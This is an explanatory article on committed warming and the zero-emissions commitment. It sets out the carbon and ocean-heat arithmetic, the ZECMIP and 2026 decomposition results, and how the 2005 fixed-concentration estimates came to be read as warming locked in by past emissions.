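# Warming in the pipeline and the zero-emissions commitment in climate science

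## What committed warming means

Committed warming is the warming still to come as a result of what people have already done. It is usually described as how much more the planet would warm if emissions stopped today. For a long time climate scientists gave a substantial figure, but they assumed that the amount of greenhouse gas in the air would stay constant, which can happen only if people keep emitting. In models where carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions stop, the amount of CO2 in the air falls and the surface warms little further for decades.

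The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines climate change commitment in its *Glossary* as the unavoidable future change that results from "inertia in the geophysical and socio-economic systems". Geophysical inertia is the slow response of the oceans, the ice and the carbon cycle. Socio-economic inertia would include a new power station that is set to burn coal for decades. Scientists mostly express the commitment as a temperature, but it also covers rainfall, extreme weather and sea level, which can keep changing after the temperature has settled.

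Public discussion often blurs these distinctions. Hausfather (2021), in *Will global warming 'stop' as soon as net-zero emissions are reached?*, noted that media reports frequently present future warming as "locked in" or "in the pipeline" regardless of what people do now. Scientists' own terms contribute to the confusion. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (2023), a review of research on what happens after emissions stop, lists "warming in the pipeline", "committed warming" and "unrealized warming" as phrases that can lead readers to confuse fixed concentrations with zero emissions.

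### Two delays

Greenhouse gases trap heat as soon as they enter the air, but the ocean delays the resulting surface warming. If the planet were all dry land, the surface would warm fully within years. But most of the surface is water several kilometres deep, and currents carry much of the trapped heat down, away from the air. As the deep water warms, it draws less heat from above, so this delay, taken alone, leads to more surface warming later.

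The carbon sinks (the ocean, plants and soils that take CO2 out of the air) also respond slowly. They absorb CO2 because the air holds more of it than it did before industrialisation, when the air and the sinks were in balance. That excess has built up over many decades, so the sinks keep absorbing CO2 after emissions stop. The remaining CO2 then traps less heat, which on its own would lead to later cooling.

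The temperature after CO2 emissions stop depends on which happens faster, the delayed warming as the ocean catches up with past emissions or the delayed cooling as the ocean and land absorb CO2. Older estimates of committed warming were much larger because they held the CO2 concentration constant, which leaves out the cooling.

### The main quantities and their present values

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that the air will hold 427.7 parts per million (ppm) of CO2 in 2026, 54% more than before industrialisation. It projects human emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes of CO2 that year, with 38.2 billion from fossil sources and 5.1 billion from land-use changes such as deforestation. Fossil emissions are projected to fall by 0.4%, but the projected total is up from 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025. Many papers count only the carbon in the CO2, in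 petagrams of carbon (PgC). One PgC is a billion tonnes of carbon, equivalent to about 3.67 billion tonnes of CO2, so the world emits nearly 12 PgC a year.

The land and ocean absorb about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit. Over the past decade, the land took up 22% and the ocean 27%, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency. The land's share varies more from year to year. It shrank sharply in 2024 under El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and recovered in 2025.

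Radiative forcing is the change in Earth's energy balance that a gas, particle or other driver causes before the surface temperature responds. It is measured in watts per square metre. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the total from human activity at 3.10 watts per square metre in 2025, relative to 1750. CO2 contributes 2.37 of that and methane 0.57.

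Aerosols, airborne particles that come mainly from burning sulphur-bearing fuel, cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. Forster and colleagues estimate their forcing at −0.96 watts per square metre, with a wide range of −1.58 to −0.40. This cooling hides part of the warming that greenhouse gases cause, an effect known as aerosol masking. Rain washes the particles out of the air within days or weeks, so the masking ends soon after the pollution stops.

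The global surface in 2025 was 1.39 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, and human activity accounts for 1.37 °C, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C. The previous year was hotter, at 1.51 °C, because natural variation added to the human-induced warming. Forster and colleagues find that human-induced warming is increasing by 0.27 °C per decade. Without the net cooling from aerosols and other human influences, well-mixed greenhouse gases would already have caused more than 1.6 °C of warming.

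Earth's energy imbalance is the sunlight the planet absorbs minus the heat it loses to space. Scientists measure it with satellites and ocean floats, and it averaged 1.12 watts per square metre over 2013–2025. A warmer planet radiates more heat, and the imbalance is the part of the forcing that this extra heat loss has not yet offset. Most of the excess heat goes into the ocean (about 91% over 1971–2018). Ocean heat uptake, the rate at which the ocean absorbs heat, keeps surface warming below its eventual level.

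The standard measure of that eventual level is equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the warming that would follow if CO2 doubled and stayed doubled until the climate, excluding ice sheets, had fully adjusted. A related measure, the realised warming fraction, divides the warming so far by the eventual warming at the same forcing. A planet that has warmed by 1 °C on its way to 2 °C has a fraction of one half. Both are hard to estimate from measurements, partly because the heat the planet sheds depends on where the ocean surface warms as well as how much. This dependence on location, called the pattern effect, arises largely through clouds.

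While ECS relates warming to the concentration of CO2, the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE) is the warming per unit of total CO2 emitted since pre-industrial times. Forster and colleagues use a median value of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. A single value can be used because the warming from CO2 rises almost linearly with the total emitted.

### Four meanings of "committed"

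Researchers have used "committed warming" to mean four different things, each based on a very different assumption about what people do next.

| Kind of commitment | What people go on doing | CO2 in the air | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-concentration commitment | Emit just enough to replace what the sinks take up, and keep up today's aerosol pollution | Stays level | °C |
| Constant-emissions commitment | Emit as much every year as they do now | Keeps rising | °C by a stated date |
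| Zero-emissions commitment (ZEC) | Emit nothing, on balance, from a given day | Falls | °C after a stated number of years |
| Commitment from existing infrastructure | Run existing power plants, vehicles and factories for their normal lives, and build no new ones that emit | Rises at first, then falls | Tonnes of CO2 |

The constant-concentration commitment, which the IPCC calls the constant composition commitment, is the warming still to come if the composition of the atmosphere, and therefore the forcing, stayed constant. Keeping it constant would require continued emissions. With the sinks taking up 49% of emissions, people would have to emit roughly 21 billion tonnes of CO2 in the first year to hold the concentration steady, and then gradually less as the sinks slowed. They would also have to keep emitting sulphur pollution. The scenario suited many older climate models, which took concentrations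 as an input. Earth system models also simulate the carbon cycle, so researchers can specify emissions, including zero emissions, and use the model to calculate the concentration. Policy had a similar history. *Net Zero* (Allen, 2022) traces the concept of net zero CO2 to an earlier focus on stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations.

If emissions stay constant, warming has no natural end point because CO2 keeps accumulating. Based on the TCRE above, each decade of emissions at the 2026 rate would add about 0.2 °C from CO2 alone. Any figure for this commitment therefore needs a date. It is also a poor measure of the warming locked in by past emissions, because most of the warming it includes would come from future emissions.

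The zero-emissions commitment is the change in global mean temperature after net CO2 emissions stop. It can be positive (further warming), negative (cooling) or zero, and it too must be given for a specific time. ZEC50, for example, is its value 50 years after emissions stop. The zero-emissions commitment is the only one of the four that excludes future emissions entirely, so it is the proper measure of what past emissions alone will do. The scenario of an overnight stop is meant to separate the effects of past emissions from those of new ones, not to forecast what will happen.

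Even a small ZEC matters a good deal for policy because it affects the remaining carbon budget, the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming reaches a given limit. The Global Carbon Project puts the budget for 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Forster and colleagues, who count from the start of 2026, put it at 130 billion. At their TCRE, 0.1 °C of warming corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes, so a ZEC of +0.1 °C would use up either budget, and one of −0.1 °C would more than double it.

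Existing infrastructure commits the world to future warming in a looser sense. Researchers assume a working life for the plants, vehicles and factories already in use, add up the CO2 they will emit before they close, and use the TCRE to convert that total into degrees of warming. Unlike the slow physical response of the deep ocean, this commitment depends on economics and politics, because the owner of a coal plant does not have to run it for forty years.

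### Stopping CO2, stopping everything, and net zero

"If emissions stopped" can refer to CO2 alone or to every emission that affects the climate, and the IPCC allows both meanings. In its widest sense, the zero-emissions commitment (ZEC) covers all greenhouse gases, aerosols and the substances that form aerosols. The CO2-only version is a subcategory that researchers use for carbon budgets. When used without qualification, ZEC means the CO2-only version.

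Stopping all emissions and stopping only CO2 would differ most in the early years. If all emissions stopped at once, the aerosols and their cooling effect would disappear within weeks, while methane's warming would fade over a decade or so and nitrous oxide would last for about a century. A complete stop would therefore bring an early burst of warming that stopping CO2 alone would not. Over centuries the difference shrinks. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* points out that the non-CO2 gases and the aerosols have had opposite effects of about the same size, and that most of them leave the air quickly compared with CO2, so the long-run temperature change depends largely on CO2 in either case. Studying CO2 alone is also practical, according to the review, because many published scenarios bring CO2 to net zero but none eliminates methane, nitrous oxide or aerosol emissions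 completely.

Net zero CO2 means that people remove as much CO2 from the air as they emit. Modellers generally treat this as equivalent to emitting none, though very large removals might alter the land sink and make the two differ. That is a distant concern for now, because new removal methods, not counting forest planting, offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project.

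Net zero greenhouse gases is a harder target than net zero CO2 because it balances all the gases together. To add them up, governments convert each into the amount of CO2 with a comparable warming effect, usually over 100 years. On that scale the world emitted 56.8 billion tonnes in 2024, of which CO2 made up about three quarters and methane 9.3 billion tonnes. Since some methane and nitrous oxide emissions will remain, reaching this target means removing more CO2 than people emit, which lowers the concentration of CO2 faster than the sinks alone would. The warming effect of methane also fades as its emissions decline. The temperature should therefore drop slowly after net zero greenhouse gases, whereas net zero CO2 holds it roughly steady. The Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* describes this difference in its account of recent Harvard research.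 Many explanations confuse the two targets. For example, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *Understanding Net Zero*, an Australian briefing note, defines net zero as a balance of all greenhouse gases but gives a stable temperature as the likely outcome, which is the result expected from balancing CO2 alone.

Under either target, the removals must result from human activity. The IPCC excludes natural uptake that people do not directly cause, such as the extra growth of forests when the air holds more CO2. National inventories count that growth as a removal wherever the land is managed. Forster and colleagues find that over the past decade land use was a source of about 5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by the IPCC's method, but a sink of 3.8 billion tonnes by the inventories' method. If governments took credit for everything the land and ocean absorb, they could declare net zero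 after cutting emissions by only about half. The concentration of CO2 would then stay level and the surface would keep warming, as in the constant-concentration case.

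## The energy and carbon arithmetic behind the two answers

The large and near-zero estimates of committed warming come from the same equations and differ only in the CO2 concentration used, which stays level for the large estimate and falls for the near-zero one.

### From CO2 to warming

The radiative forcing from CO2 depends on the ratio between its concentration now, C, and its concentration before industrialisation, C₀:

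F = 5.35 ln(C/C₀)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and F is in watts per square metre. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of CO2 adds the same 3.71 watts per square metre, and each extra ppm adds less forcing than the one before. At 550 ppm, one more ppm adds about half as much as it would have in pre-industrial air. The formula is an approximation, and climate models depart from it slightly.

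To get from forcing to temperature, MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020), in *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, start from a heat balance that climate scientists have used since the 1980s. Their paper reports the Zero Emissions Commitment Model Intercomparison Project (ZECMIP), in which 18 models stopped emitting CO2. The balance is:

λT = F − εN

T is the warming so far. The feedback parameter, λ, is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. N is the rate at which the planet takes up heat, nearly all of it into the ocean. The efficacy, ε, is a correction factor that can be taken as 1 for now, and the product εN is the effective ocean heat uptake. The surface has warmed just enough to lose to space the part of the forcing that the ocean is not currently absorbing.

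If the concentration stays fixed for long enough, the ocean stops taking up heat, N drops to zero and the warming reaches F/λ. For doubled CO2, this warming is the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), so λ is 3.71 divided by the ECS. The warming still to come at a fixed concentration is εN/λ, so a large heat uptake today means a large constant-concentration commitment.

### Two boxes for the ocean

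The balance holds at any one moment but doesn't tell us how fast the ocean catches up. For that, Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment*, a preprint still under review, use a standard model that divides the climate into two boxes. The upper box holds the atmosphere and the upper ocean, and its temperature, T₁, is the surface temperature. The lower box is the deep ocean, at temperature T₂. Both temperatures are changes since pre-industrial times, and h₁ and h₂ are the heat capacities of the boxes:

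h₁ × (rate of change of T₁) = F − λT₁ − εγ(T₁ − T₂)

h₂ × (rate of change of T₂) = γ(T₁ − T₂)

The upper box gains heat from the forcing, loses some to space as it warms, and passes some to the deep ocean. The flow into the deep ocean equals the temperature difference between the two boxes multiplied by an exchange coefficient, γ. As the deep ocean warms, this difference shrinks and the flow weakens. At equilibrium the difference is zero, so both exchange terms vanish and the first equation reduces to λT = F.

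After a sudden increase in forcing, this system warms on two timescales. The fast response takes roughly 3 to 8 years and typically delivers 60 to 80% of the eventual warming. The slow response delivers the rest over roughly 200 to 600 years, or closer to a thousand in larger models run to equilibrium.

Real forcing has built up gradually, so the fast response has had time to keep up. Sanderson and colleagues illustrate this with a century of steadily growing forcing, a fast timescale of 4 years and a slow one of 250 years. At the end of the century, the fast response is only about 4% below its equilibrium value, while the slow response is about 80% below. Nearly all the "warming in the pipeline" is therefore in the slow response, and if the concentration stayed fixed, it would appear as slowly as the deep ocean warms.

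### What the efficacy factor does

The efficacy, ε, represents the pattern effect. While the deep ocean absorbs heat, the surface warms in a pattern that lets the planet shed more heat per degree of warming than it will at equilibrium. The Southern Ocean and the eastern tropical Pacific matter most to this effect. MacDougall and colleagues add that heat uptake at high latitudes cools the atmosphere more than the same uptake in the tropics. When the efficacy is above 1, each watt of ocean heat uptake holds the surface temperature down more than a one-watt cut in forcing would.

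The factor ε multiplies the heat that leaves the upper box but not the heat that arrives in the lower one, and one referee of the preprint *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* was concerned that this violated conservation of energy. In his replies to the referees, posted in August 2026, Sanderson explained that only γ(T₁ − T₂) goes into the deep ocean, while the extra (ε − 1)γ(T₁ − T₂) goes out to space. For instance, if the effective heat uptake were 1.3 watts per square metre and the efficacy 1.3, the ocean would absorb 1.0 watts per square metre, and the warming pattern would cause the other 0.3 to be lost to space.

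Surface temperatures alone are not enough to determine the efficacy, ε, because a model with a high efficacy and a small deep ocean produces the same surface warming as one with an efficacy of 1 and a larger deep ocean that takes up heat more strongly. Only measurements of the radiation entering and leaving the planet can distinguish the two. Sanderson and colleagues therefore set ε to 1 in their main calculations and estimated it separately for the eight models that supplied radiation data.

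### A worked example

This example uses illustrative inputs and assumes that CO2 is the only influence on the climate. Suppose that the ECS is 3 °C and that, by the day emissions stop, CO2 has risen from 284.3 to 550 ppm and the surface has warmed by 1.8 °C. In the ZECMIP simulations, CO2 concentrations were between 500 and 600 ppm when emissions stopped after a total of 1,000 PgC, so 550 ppm is a reasonable middle value.

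The forcing is 5.35 × ln(550/284.3), or about 3.53 watts per square metre. With an ECS of 3 °C, λ is 3.71/3, or 1.24 watts per square metre per degree. If CO2 stayed at 550 ppm, the warming would eventually reach 3.53/1.24, or about 2.86 °C. Since 1.8 °C has already happened, the constant-concentration commitment is the remaining 1.06 °C or so.

Carbon sinks continue to remove CO2 from the atmosphere after emissions stop. In ZECMIP, the concentration fell by an average of 76 ppm in the first 50 years, which in this example would bring it down to 474 ppm and reduce the forcing by 0.8 watts per square metre. The table shows what the surface balance then requires for the temperature to stay at 1.8 °C.

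| | Emissions stop | 50 years later, temperature unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 | 550 ppm | 474 ppm |
| Forcing (W/m²) | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Extra heat loss at 1.8 °C of warming (W/m²) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Effective heat uptake (W/m²) | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Eventual warming if CO2 stayed at this level | 2.86 °C | 2.21 °C |

The temperature stays level if the effective heat uptake also falls by 0.8 watts per square metre, from 1.3 to 0.5. Some of that fall comes quickly, because the upper ocean stops storing more heat once the surface stops warming. The rest comes as the deep ocean warms and takes up less heat. If the heat uptake fell by 1.0 instead of 0.8, the surface would warm by about 0.16 °C, and if it fell by only 0.6, the surface would cool by about the same amount.

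Even after 50 years the surface would not be in equilibrium, because warming would eventually reach 2.21 °C if CO2 stayed at 474 ppm. CO2 would have to fall further, to about 431 ppm, for the equilibrium warming to be 1.8 °C. The temperature therefore stays level after emissions stop only if the carbon sinks keep removing CO2 for as long as the deep ocean keeps warming.

The same numbers can be used to estimate how much people would have to emit to keep CO2 at 550 ppm instead. One ppm of CO2 in the air contains 2.124 PgC, so a fall of 76 ppm means the land and ocean have taken up about 160 PgC, almost 14 years of emissions at the current rate. People would have to emit at least that much over the 50 years to replace it, and in practice more, because the sinks absorb more when the air holds more CO2.

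### How ZECMIP divides up the balance

MacDougall and colleagues wanted to know why some models warm after emissions stop and others cool, so they rewrote the surface balance to separate the causes. They first asked how each term changes over time. The rate of change of the forcing is a constant, R, multiplied by the fractional rate of change of CO2 (R is the 5.35 in the formula above, though it varies from model to model). Once emissions are zero, CO2 can change only through the flows into the ocean and the land. Adding up the changes since emissions stopped gives:

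λ × ZEC = −F(ocean) − F(land) − ε(N − N₀)

F(ocean) is the forcing removed by the carbon that the ocean has absorbed since emissions stopped. It equals R multiplied by the sum of each year's ocean uptake divided by the amount of CO2 in the air that year. F(land) is the same quantity for plants and soils. N₀ is the heat uptake on the day emissions stopped. Heat uptake, N, declines afterwards, so N − N₀ is negative and the last term is positive. That term contributes warming, which the two carbon terms normally oppose.

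In the worked example, F(ocean) and F(land) would together total 0.8 watts per square metre. Their shares vary widely between models. The land accounted for most of the lost forcing in the Canadian model CanESM5 and the French model CNRM-ESM2-1. The ocean accounted for most of it in five others, and both contributed substantially in the rest.

But in every model that the team could analyse this way, the ocean's carbon uptake removed less forcing than the decline in its heat uptake added back, so with the ocean alone the surface would have kept warming. Over the first few decades, the land sink has to make up the difference. This worried MacDougall and colleagues because models disagree strongly about the land, and many omit thawing permafrost or the shortage of nutrients that can limit plant growth. Median land uptake after emissions stopped differed little between models that include the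 nitrogen cycle (68 PgC) and those that do not (63 PgC), though the models with nitrogen agreed with each other much better.

The heat term is also uncertain because it depends on the efficacy, which the team calculated while CO2 was rising and then applied to a period when it was falling. Fifty years after emissions stopped, the efficacy had changed by 3.5 to 25% in four models where the team could track it year by year, so they gave it an uncertainty of 30%. If the heat term is 0.8 watts per square metre, as in the example, a 30% error amounts to about 0.2 °C, which is as large as many models' ZEC.

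### The 2026 decomposition

Sanderson and colleagues divide ZEC into a thermal part and a carbon part. They used simulations from ten Earth system models in which emissions run at 10 PgC a year for a century and then stop. To each model they fitted a simple one that joins the two ocean boxes to a carbon cycle, in which several sinks absorb CO2 at different speeds and weaken as the planet warms. The simple model can isolate the thermal part by holding CO2 fixed after emissions stop, which the Earth system models did not do.

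Averaged over the ten models, unrealised warming adds 0.22 °C in the first 50 years and the removal of CO2 subtracts 0.23 °C, for a net change of about −0.01 °C. After 100 years both contributions are larger, at +0.34 and −0.36 °C, but they still nearly cancel. The net change varies widely among models, mostly because of differences in unrealised warming.

The preprint condenses this into a formula meant for roughly 50 to 100 years after emissions stop:

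ZEC ≈ T₀(1/r − 1) × t/τ + (δF/λ) × q × (1 − e^(−t/τc))

The first term is the thermal part. T₀ is the warming when emissions stop, r is the realised warming fraction, and T₀(1/r − 1) is the warming still to come at a fixed concentration. The fraction t/τ, the years elapsed divided by the slow ocean timescale, is the share of that warming that has reached the surface. In the worked example, 1.06 °C is still to come. About 0.21 °C of that would arrive in 50 years with a slow timescale of 250 years, but only 0.12 °C with a timescale of 440 years, a median for the preprint's fitted models. Because this warming arrives slowly, a lower realised warming fraction raises ZEC by much less than it raises the constant-concentration commitment.

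The second term is the carbon part. δF is the negative change in forcing that would result if the sinks absorbed all the CO2 they can, and dividing it by λ converts it to degrees. The last bracket is the share of that change completed after t years, with a carbon timescale, τc, of about 30 to 80 years. The remaining factor, q, is less than 1 because the deep ocean responds slowly to cooling as well as to warming.

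The two schemes assign some effects to different terms. The 0.8 watts per square metre of lost forcing in the worked example would cool the surface by 0.64 °C at equilibrium, much more than the preprint's 0.23 °C. Part of the reason is that falling CO2 reduces the flow of heat into the ocean, which limits the cooling. MacDougall and colleagues count that reduction in their heat term, while Sanderson and colleagues count it in the carbon term. Figures from one scheme therefore can't be used in the other.

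The preprint's abstract states that the formula reproduces the Earth system models' values to within about 0.03 °C, but that figure comes from comparing the formula with the fitted simple model, which mostly checks the algebra. In the replies to the referees, Sanderson put the typical error against the Earth system models' own ZEC at about 0.10 °C, not much less than the 0.12 °C spread among those models. The formula's values for individual models are therefore not very reliable, though he considers the distribution across all ten more robust because the errors do not all point the same way.

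The team has refitted everything since the preprint appeared. A referee had noticed inconsistent values for the strength of the feedback between warming and the sinks, and the team found that an upper limit on that parameter had been too low for four of the ten models. Sanderson reports that the near-cancellation still holds under the new fit and is slightly cleaner, but the figures may change in the final version. Both referees were favourable, and one recommended publication outright.

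### A law or a coincidence?

The two delays are bound to work against each other, but it is much less obvious why their effects should be nearly equal.

The usual explanation is that currents and mixing carry heat and dissolved carbon down in the same water, from the surface into the thermocline, the layer where temperature drops quickly with depth. An ocean that moves heat downward slowly should therefore move carbon downward slowly too. Séférian, Bossy and colleagues (2024), in *Physical inconsistencies in the representation of the ocean heat-carbon nexus*, use the term "ocean heat-carbon nexus" for these linked processes, from exchange at the sea surface to storage at depth, and consider them crucial to how the climate responds to net zero CO2 emissions.

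Some model results support this. Brovkin, Sanderson and colleagues (2025), in *On a simplified solution of climate-carbon dynamics in idealized flat10MIP simulations*, examined the same kind of experiment as the 2026 preprint, a century of constant emissions, and found that the total carbon in the ocean rises roughly in line with the total heat. The match is imperfect because seawater absorbs CO2 less readily as it warms and as its CO2 content rises. The match also holds only for the running totals, not for the yearly flows.

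Carbon uptake and heat uptake enter the ZECMIP equation differently. The equation uses the total carbon taken up since emissions stopped, but the rate of heat uptake at a given moment. Even if heat and carbon uptake stayed in fixed proportion, their effects on surface temperature would not necessarily cancel.

Land carbon uptake is a bigger problem for the idea that the balance is a law. The ZECMIP results show that over decades the ocean takes up too little carbon to produce the balance without forests and soils. Their uptake depends on photosynthesis, decay and nutrients, which ocean currents do not control. Shared ocean circulation may explain much of the balance over many centuries, when the ocean dominates, but it cannot explain the near-balance after 50 years.

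Sanderson and colleagues call the match a "physical coincidence" in their introduction, but elsewhere judge it "unlikely to be mere coincidence" and suggest that the link between ocean heat and carbon may partly constrain it. Across their fitted models, the thermal and carbon parts show almost no correlation, which is hard to reconcile with a strong link. But their simple model gives heat and carbon separate timescales, so it may not capture a connection that exists in the large models.

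The near-cancellation of the thermal and carbon parts looks like a partial coincidence, though shared ocean physics makes it more likely. It probably does not hold at every level of emissions, because in the preprint's calculations the thermal part grows faster than the carbon part as cumulative emissions rise, which pushes ZEC upwards.

### Why warming follows total emissions

The transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE) can be a single number only if two further conditions hold. The thousandth PgC must warm the planet about as much as the hundredth did, and CO2 emitted long ago must cause about as much warming today as CO2 emitted recently. Both conditions hold because of effects that offset each other.

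Forcing rises with the logarithm of CO2 concentration, so each additional ppm adds less forcing, which works against the first condition. Carbon sinks weaken as CO2 and temperature rise, so a larger share of each new tonne stays in the air, and this compensates for the smaller forcing per ppm.

Brovkin and colleagues show how the two fit together. They combine the heat balance, with the efficacy left out, with two regularities in the models: land and ocean carbon uptake rise almost in step, and ocean carbon rises roughly in step with ocean heat. That reduces the problem to a single equation for the carbon in the air:

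rate of change of carbon in the air = E − kη(F − λT)

E is the yearly emissions, and F − λT is the heat going into the ocean. The factor η converts that heat into ocean carbon, and k scales the result up to include the land. If forcing rose in direct proportion to CO2, the share of emissions remaining in the air would fall and then level off. Because forcing instead rises with the logarithm of CO2, the share begins to rise after 30 to 40 years of constant emissions, by about enough to make up for the weaker forcing from each added unit of CO2.

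Their calculation assumes, and so does not prove, that the TCRE is constant. It shows how the airborne share of CO2 must behave if warming is to follow total emissions. CO2 in the German model MPI-ESM behaves that way with little adjustment. For most of the other models, the team had to change the feedback parameter to get a good fit. They left out the Australian model ACCESS, in which the land stops keeping pace with the ocean after about 30 years. The regularities are known to hold in most models only up to about 1,000 PgC of emissions, or 560 ppm of CO2.

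The second condition, that the age of the emissions should not matter, depends on the same balance as ZEC. The warming from a given batch of CO2 persists because the ocean's delayed warming offsets the cooling caused by sinks removing CO2. ZECMIP tested this by releasing 1,000 PgC in nine models along two pathways, one in which emissions rose and then ended abruptly and another in which they followed a bell-shaped curve over 100 years. By the end of the 100 years, the two temperatures were very close in all nine models, and in seven of them they were indistinguishable from then on. Where a model's thermal and carbon effects do not balance, ZEC measures how far warming drifts from strict proportion to total emissions.

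## Model experiments that hold concentrations fixed

The idea of locked-in warming dates from 1979, when a study group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated for the US National Research Council how far the planet would eventually warm if CO2 doubled. The group said little about timing, except that the ocean could delay the full warming by several decades. The foreword to its report compared the ocean to a flywheel and warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

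### Why a sensitive climate responds slowly

In the 1980s, James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies estimated how long the delay might be. Hansen (1984) started with the mixed layer, the top of the ocean that wind and waves keep stirred. On its own, this layer would complete about two thirds of its warming in roughly 15 years. In that time, a good deal of heat would pass into the water below, slowing the surface warming further. If feedbacks multiply the direct warming from CO2 by three or four, the response time rises to about a century. A highly sensitive planet sheds little extra heat for each degree it warms, so it must warm more to regain balance, which takes longer.

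This makes sensitivity hard to infer from past warming. Half a degree of warming could be nearly all of the eventual warming if sensitivity is low, or less than half of it if sensitivity is high. Hansen objected that a 1983 assessment of CO2 had biased its estimate low by assuming a 15-year response regardless of sensitivity.

A year later, *Climate Response Times* (Hansen, Russell and colleagues, 1985) used simple ocean models to compare the warming so far with the eventual warming from the gases already in the air, which implicitly holds those gases at their current level. Hansen and colleagues concluded that if the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) was 3 °C or more, most of the warming from the gases people had added had probably not yet happened. Their summary gave no figures for the remaining warming or for sea level, but it too questioned a policy of "wait and see".

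### Two papers in 2005

The best-known numbers came from two papers that *Science* published together in March 2005. Both came from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), and both used models that kept the composition of the atmosphere as it was in 2000.

Tom Wigley, who wrote the first, used MAGICC, a simple climate model that runs quickly enough to test many combinations of assumptions. He also estimated the remaining warming with a short calculation from the heat balance. He took a forcing to date of 1.7 watts per square metre, warming so far of 0.7 °C and an ECS of 2.6 °C, which give an imbalance of 0.7 watts per square metre and about 0.5 °C of further warming. With the imbalance of 1.12 watts per square metre measured over 2013–2025 and an ECS of 3 °C, the same calculation gives about 0.9 °C.

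Wigley's estimates of further warming ranged from about 0.2 °C to more than 1 °C, depending mostly on the ECS and how much cooling he attributed to aerosols. Sea level rose by about 10 centimetres per century, with an extreme range of 1 to 30, and was still rising when his runs ended in 2400. When he held emissions constant instead of concentrations, warming reached 2 to 6 °C by 2400 and sea level rose by about 25 centimetres per century.

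Wigley's estimates at fixed concentrations include more than the effect of past emissions. In his central estimate, past changes in the sun and in volcanic eruptions accounted for 64% of the committed warming in 2050 and 52% in 2400, so human activity accounted for less than half. About 40% of the committed sea-level rise came from processes that his method treated as independent of recent forcing, such as the ice sheets' slow adjustment to much older climate changes.

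In the second paper, Gerald Meehl and colleagues used two three-dimensional models of the atmosphere and ocean, the Parallel Climate Model (PCM) and the newer Community Climate System Model (CCSM3). They ran each several times to average out natural variation. By the end of the century, PCM had warmed by 0.4 °C and CCSM3 by 0.6 °C relative to the 1980–1999 average, so both figures include a little warming that had already happened by 2000.

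Part of the difference between the two models came from their ECS, which was 2.1 °C in PCM and 2.7 °C in CCSM3. Another part came from the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries surface water into the deep ocean. This circulation was stronger in PCM and recovered sooner once concentrations stopped rising, which the team linked to PCM's smaller warming commitment.

Seawater expands as it warms, and by 2100 this expansion had raised sea level more than three times as much as it had in the same models over the twentieth century. The Engineer's *Climate change inevitable*, a news report on the study, put the further rise at 11 centimetres. The expansion had not begun to level off after a century, although the surface warming had. Neither model included melting glaciers or ice sheets, so Meehl's team described their sea-level figures as minimum values.

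### How the IPCC presented the result

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) combined results from a larger group of models. With all forcing held at its 2000 level, average warming was about 0.6 °C by the 2090s, relative to 1980–1999, with a likely range of 0.3 to 0.9 °C. The warming rate over the first two decades of the century was about 0.1 °C per decade, half the rate the IPCC expected under its emissions scenarios. Precipitation increased by about 1.1% by 2100. In two further experiments, the models followed a scenario to 2100 and concentrations were then held fixed, at about 550 ppm of CO2 in one and 700 ppm in the other. Both produced roughly another 0.5 °C of warming over the following century.

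The IPCC distinguished the constant-composition, constant-emission and zero-emission commitments, and cautioned readers not to confuse its results with "unavoidable climate change". It argued that the unavoidable change would surely be greater over the next half century, because nobody could stabilise the forcing immediately, but could be smaller in the very long term, because people might bring the forcing back down.

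But the same passage also called the constant-composition case "committed warming". Without the definition, that phrase sounds like it means the warming that past emissions have made inevitable.

### How the condition dropped out

The confusion had already appeared in publicity for the 2005 study. NERSC's *Climate Models Show That Sea Level Rise from Thermal Expansion Is Inevitable* (2005), from one of the US computing centres that ran the models, first stated the condition correctly, as greenhouse gases "stabilized in the year 2000", but its next paragraph said the same result would occur "Even if no more greenhouse gases were added to the atmosphere". The Engineer used the same wording. It also quoted Meehl, who attributed the commitment to gases "we have already put into the atmosphere" but in his next sentence correctly described the condition as stabilised concentrations.

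The wording is defensible if "added" means the net addition after sinks have absorbed some of the emissions. But most readers would take adding no more greenhouse gas to mean emitting none, and no one ran that experiment for the paper.

By 2010 the figure was standard. Armour and Roe (2010) cited both 2005 studies for the estimate that about 0.6 °C of further warming was "in the pipeline" if atmospheric composition stayed as it was, and noted that other researchers thought this would bring the climate close to dangerous levels of change.

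### What it takes to hold CO2 steady

The error is easiest to see in the carbon budget. Atmospheric CO2 stays constant only if people emit exactly as much as the land and ocean absorb. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026), the Global Carbon Project's annual scientific report, puts emissions in 2025 at 11.7 PgC. It estimates that the ocean absorbed 3.2 PgC and the land 3.6 PgC, while the amount in the air grew by 4.4 PgC. Those three add up to 11.2 PgC, and the missing 0.5 PgC reflects errors in the estimates.

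A single year is a poor guide, though, because the land sink varies widely. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the land sink in 2025 was the largest on record. Atmospheric carbon grew by 8.0 PgC in 2024, during El Niño, nearly twice the increase in 2025. The table shows how much the choice of years matters. Its ten-year figure combines average fossil emissions of 36.5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year (Friedlingstein, 2026), land-use emissions of 4.9 billion tonnes (Carbon Brief), and the 49% share that the sinks absorb.

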